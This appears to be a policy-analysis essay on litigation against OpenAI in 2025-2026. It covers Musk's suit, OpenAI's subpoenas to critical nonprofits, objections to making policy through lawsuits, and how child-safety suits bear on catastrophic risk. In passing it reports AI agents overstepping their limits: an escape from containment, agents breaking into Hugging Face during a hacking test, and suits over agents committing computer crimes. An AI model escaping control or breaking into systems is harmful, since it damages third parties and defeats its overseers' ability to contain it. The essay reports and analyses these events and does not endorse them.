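Rivals can pay for lawyers and may know a lot about the defendant, but they also benefit if it loses. In December 2024 Meta wrote to Bonta asking him to block OpenAI's conversion. Two years later, Meta was a defendant in the nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier development. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. OpenAI called the bid a sham and countersued.

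When the trial opened in April 2026, Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity". His company xAI and the Justice Department were then challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). xAI was also fighting California's law on disclosing training data. To defend the California law, LASST assembled a 29-member coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety groups, scholars and others. Its members included the youth-led advocacy group Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI, and Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who had represented the twelve former employees.

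Those allies were fairly consistent, since they wanted developers to keep their promises and disclose more, whoever owned the company. Musk's position is harder to defend on principle. His motives had no bearing on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and the jury rejected his claims because he filed them too late, so nobody can tell how much his motives hurt him at trial. But his motives did give OpenAI a reason to investigate his allies.

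### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI used discovery in the Musk case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included Encode, the Midas Project, LASST, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that Musk had once funded. In August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked about Encode's campaign for SB 53, which was then under way. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had talked to about the restructuring.

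Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had backed Musk in court. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and he called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin and Johnston replied that Musk had not funded their groups. Calvin also said Encode had refused to hand over documents and that OpenAI never followed up. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

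OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking Encode about Musk's money, because a judge reading a supporter's brief might want to know if the plaintiff had paid for it. Its request for messages about SB 53 had a much less clear connection to Musk's donations. A group can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena, but hiring a lawyer to do so is a serious expense for an organization with a handful of staff. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. Former employees may also hesitate to talk to a group if OpenAI could later obtain their names.

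### The case against making policy by lawsuit

OpenAI's main public objection is that it is being treated unequally. It told the eight states that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", and it raised the same objection to California's suit. The objection has some merit, but OpenAI was a natural place for enforcers to start because it has very many users and had the most serious known escape. Waiting for a rule that covers everyone would also mean waiting for Congress.

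The industry's campaign groups worry more about innovation and China. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, argues that conflicting state rules would slow American companies and help China take the lead. It campaigns mainly over legislation, but conflicting court orders could also slow them. The argument is strong against an order that stops one American developer from training models while its foreign rivals continue, but weak against an order to seal off a hacking test, because letting agents break into Hugging Face did not help the United States stay ahead of China.

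Other critics object to making policy through legal action, whoever the defendant is. Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, complained in 2000 that the government's tobacco and gun lawsuits bypassed democracy, because officials and companies negotiated in private over policies that legislators should have debated. The same complaint applies to OpenAI's restructuring terms, which the public saw only after the attorneys general agreed to them. Defenders can answer that voters elect most attorneys general and that legislatures can change the law if they dislike the result.

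In 2005, after more than 30 cities and counties had sued gun makers, mostly over how they sold and distributed their products, Congress passed a statute that blocked most such suits. If lawsuits seemed to threaten AI products that millions of people like, developers might win similar protection from Congress, which could also block the claims that safety groups value most. That is less likely if the coalition bringing the suits includes Republicans, because Congress would then be overriding attorneys general from both parties.

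### Child safety and catastrophe

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that acting on near-term injuries can help with larger dangers. In September 2025 Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT, called them unacceptable, and said that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. The terms they obtained the next month cover safety in general, including the power to halt a release. Safety was already part of their review, so the deaths may only have added urgency.

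The October 2026 suits also combine the two subjects. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits mostly concern false assurances, violence, suicide and children's data, but also cover agents that commit computer crimes, and that Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents. The states also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Eight attorneys general probably would not have sued over self-improvement alone. Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, went further by joining the suit to freeze frontier development.

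There is also evidence of displacement. *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) appeared on November 17, 2026, the day after California sued over the Hugging Face attack. Companies can satisfy many child-safety demands without changing how they train or contain models. OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and its new ChatGPT for Teens. It can also reach separate agreements with some critics. In January 2026, it and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, backed a single California ballot proposal on chatbots and minors after each had proposed its own.

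No published study seems to have measured whether lawsuits over present injuries make enforcers more or less likely to act on catastrophic risk. The closest research, published in 2025, tested for an effect in the other direction. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. This suggests that the public can worry about both, but surveys can't show which demands an attorney general will give up in a negotiation.

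The wide coalition has probably helped so far, because it has brought subpoenas, money and bipartisan support that safety groups could not have obtained alone. The danger is that in a settlement, the eight states could accept a large payment, age checks and stricter rules for teenagers from OpenAI, and drop the request about self-improving models without disappointing many voters. Safety groups would do better to press for a term that parents also want, such as an outside auditor who can confirm that OpenAI finished testing a model before releasing it.
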